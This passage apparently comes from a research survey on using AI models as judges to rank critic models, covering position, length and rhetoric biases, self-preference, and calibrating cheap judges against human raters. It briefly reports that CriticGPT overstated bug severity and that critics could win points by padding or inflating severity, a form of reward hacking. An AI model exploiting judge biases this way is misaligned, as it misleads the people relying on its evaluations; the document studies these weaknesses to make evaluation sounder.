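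These results do not establish that Claude Opus 4.8 is a better judge than a lawyer, because a grader that always chose the longer document would have scored 99.3%. Yang and colleagues tested longer versions of the weaker documents only on people. The comparison is also limited because another Claude model wrote all the documents.

Agreement with human raters doesn't prove that an AI judge is reliable either. GPT-5.4-mini's rankings of the three quality levels correlated more strongly with the lawyers' rankings (0.61 on average) than GPT-5.4's did (0.38). But surface features such as word count, readability and the number of headings predicted the smaller model's choices best, the lawyers' less well and GPT-5.4's worst. The smaller model may have agreed with the lawyers partly because the same surface features influenced both.

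### Rankings against the right answers

When questions have known answers, researchers can check a judge's ranking without relying on anyone's taste. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) did this for 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and school mathematics. A judge saw two answers, but not the solution, and chose which was more likely to be right. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the models' actual accuracy.

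With the small open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, only 6% to 9% of the pairs of models were in the wrong order on four of the five benchmarks. The fifth, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions, and the judge itself answered only 4.9% of them correctly. Its comparisons still put only 20% of the pairs in the wrong order, where a random ranking would average 50%. When it instead marked each answer as right or wrong, 38.2% of the pairs were in the wrong order. With OpenAI's stronger o3 as the judge, however, marking single answers did slightly better on average than comparing them.

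In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide them. Rankings fitted to these pairs alone still followed accuracy fairly well, partly because weaker models often fail to stop after their final answer and repeat themselves. To test whether repetition sways a judge, Remeli and Hardt added it to the end of one answer in each of 500 pairs and had o3 judge them. When both answers were right or both were wrong, repetition in the first answer lowered its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When exactly one was right, repetition had no clear effect.

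This is encouraging for AI judges but doesn't carry over directly to critics. The repetition helped the ranking only because it happened to coincide with wrong answers, and a developer can remove it without making a model more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test models trained to win comparisons. They also dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, while critics in a study may be nearly equal. And a critique makes several claims of varying importance, so its correctness doesn't depend on a single answer.

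### Position and length

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* measured how much the order of two texts affects which one a judge prefers. Four judges compared summaries of 200 news articles. They saw each pair in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. Depending on the judge and the layout, they chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, whereas random choice would do so in 50%. The favoured position was usually the one next to the article.

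The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, records a win only if the two verdicts agree. This removes the advantage a critique gets from its position, but it turns every reversal into a tie. If ties count as half wins and 53% of verdicts reverse, a critic that won all the other pairs would have a preference rate of only 73.5%, a lead of 177 Elo points. Judging each pair once in a random order gives the same preference rate on average, with more noise. In the summary study, letting judges declare a tie and making them assess each criterion before deciding cut the disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

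The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winners and losers differed by only about 14 words on average. When the researchers forced all summaries to the same share of the article's length, the figure fell to 57%, which reduced the longer summary's Elo advantage from 182 points to 49, though longer summaries may have deserved some of their original advantage.

Comparisons alone can't show how much a judge's preference for length affects the scores. Suppose a critic's chance of winning depends on $\theta_i + \beta x_i$, where $\theta_i$ is its quality, $x_i$ is the length of its critiques and $\beta$ is the judge's preference for length. Raising $\beta$ by 1 and lowering each $\theta_i$ by $x_i$ changes none of the predictions, so the data can't show whether a critic wins because its critiques are good or because they are long. To separate the two effects, researchers need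 either an assumption about $\beta$ or an experiment, such as padding some critiques with empty text.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested fifteen judges and found that cheap judges strongly preferred elaborate answers, while the most capable showed no such preference. Researchers should therefore run the padding test on the judge they plan to use.

### Rhetoric

AI evaluators also respond to emphasis. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told two AI models to rewrite 120 conference papers in opposite directions on six aspects of style without changing the science. Five AI reviewers then scored the rewritten papers. More emphasis on the reported evidence raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average and by 0.93 in the most sensitive setting. More cautious claims of novelty lowered it by 0.35 on average and by up to 0.73. More sophisticated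 vocabulary made almost no difference.

These scores were for papers, and some rewrites may have changed more than the style. But a critic can also vary its emphasis by calling a missing check either a possible weakness or a critical vulnerability, and CriticGPT tended to overstate severity. If an AI judge responds to such wording as these reviewers did, a critic could gain Elo points by describing the same bugs as more severe.

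### Why a blind judge still favours its own model

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which were unsigned and in random order. The measure of bias for an answer is

$$\text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its own model}.$$

Because the answer stays the same, a model is not counted as biased merely for writing well. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Moving up one place among eight means beating one more of seven opponents, so 1.22 places add about 17 percentage points to a preference rate. A model that would otherwise win half its comparisons would gain a lead of about 126 Elo points.

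Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding the names did not help prevent it. A judge can favor its own text without being told who wrote it. The model chose those words and arguments because it assigned them a high probability, and it may rate them highly for the same reason. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI judges overrated texts that were easy for them to predict. Errors shared by writer and judge have the same effect, since a model that wrongly treats a drug as safe will recommend it and then approve the recommendation.

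Disguising a model's style reduces self-preference only up to a point. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced judges' preference for their own answers, but the preference came back when differences in style were neutralised more completely. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided style altogether by having ten models judge lists of story constraints chosen from a common pool. Without labels, the preference disappeared. With labels, judges raised the scores of lists marked as their own and lowered the scores of lists marked as another model's, whichever model had really made them, so it is still worth hiding the names.

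The size of the bias is uncertain. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recalculated it against a corrected baseline. On a set of mathematics problems, the estimates for five small and mid-sized judges fell by more than half, with one falling below zero. The summary study found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged. The safest choice is a judge from a company whose models wrote none of the critiques. If all the critics are built on the same model, a judge from that family is less of a problem, because the bias favours none of them.

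### Can a judge reward a bug report it could not have written?

A critic is most valuable when it finds a bug that others miss, and the judge may also miss that bug on its own. The judge can still choose the better critique if checking a reported bug is easier than finding it. The SimpleQA result suggests that a judge can rank answers it could rarely have given itself.

How an AI judge chooses when it can't tell which critique is right can determine which critic ranks higher. Suppose one critique correctly describes a subtle bug and another reports a convincing false one, and the judge can check the claims in 40% of such cases. If it guesses at random in the rest, it picks the right critique 40% + 30% = 70% of the time. With enough comparisons, the better critic comes out ahead, though by less than it should. But if the judge instead picks whichever critique sounds more certain, and that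 is the false one, it is right only 40% of the time, and more comparisons would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

A reference bug makes the task much easier for an AI judge, as it does for people, because the judge only has to decide whether a critique describes that bug. The AI judge in the ProReviewer test with planted errors had this kind of task.

The description of the reference bug doesn't help the judge detect hallucinated bugs. To check a critique's other claims, the judge has to examine the program and preferably run it. The panel that checked bug reports for Paina and colleagues showed that AI systems can do this fairly well. But a judge built on the same model as the critic may accept the critic's false claims. A judge given the reference bug may also undervalue a critique that misses it but finds another serious one.

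### Calibrating a cheap judge

Researchers don't have to choose between people and AI judges. Sood describes a way to combine them:

1. A cheap judge compares critics A and B on every problem. Its margin $z$ is positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B.
2. Trusted raters judge a small random sample of the same comparisons.
3. From this sample, the researchers estimate $m(z)$, the chance that a trusted rater prefers A when the judge's margin is $z$.
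4. They average this chance over all $n$ comparisons:

$$\hat\theta_{A,B} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat m(z_i).$$

Suppose the judge prefers A in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, prefers B in 200 and calls 100 a tie. Taken at face value, that is a preference rate of 75% and a lead of 191 Elo points. In a sample of 200, people agree with the judge's choices 73.6% of the time, the rate at which the cheap judge in Sood's data agreed with GPT-5, and split evenly where it sees a tie. The calibrated preference rate is

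$$0.7 \times 0.736 + 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.264 = 61.8\%,$$

which is a lead of only 84 points.

Sood warns that the error margins must include the uncertainty in $m$. Here the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, but treating $m$ as exact would give 0.6. More AI judgments would barely reduce the error, because most of it comes from the 200 human judgments. Even so, human raters alone would need about 850 comparisons to reach the same standard error.

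That saving depends on the judge being right as often when it picks A as when it picks B. If it is biased toward A's style, its choices of A will be wrong more often. Estimating the two error rates separately removes this bias but raises the standard error to about 3.2 points, compared with 3.4 for the 200 human comparisons alone. The cheap judge then adds only as much precision as about 30 extra human comparisons. A judge that agreed with people 82% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.4 did in the ActReview test, could add as much as about 140.
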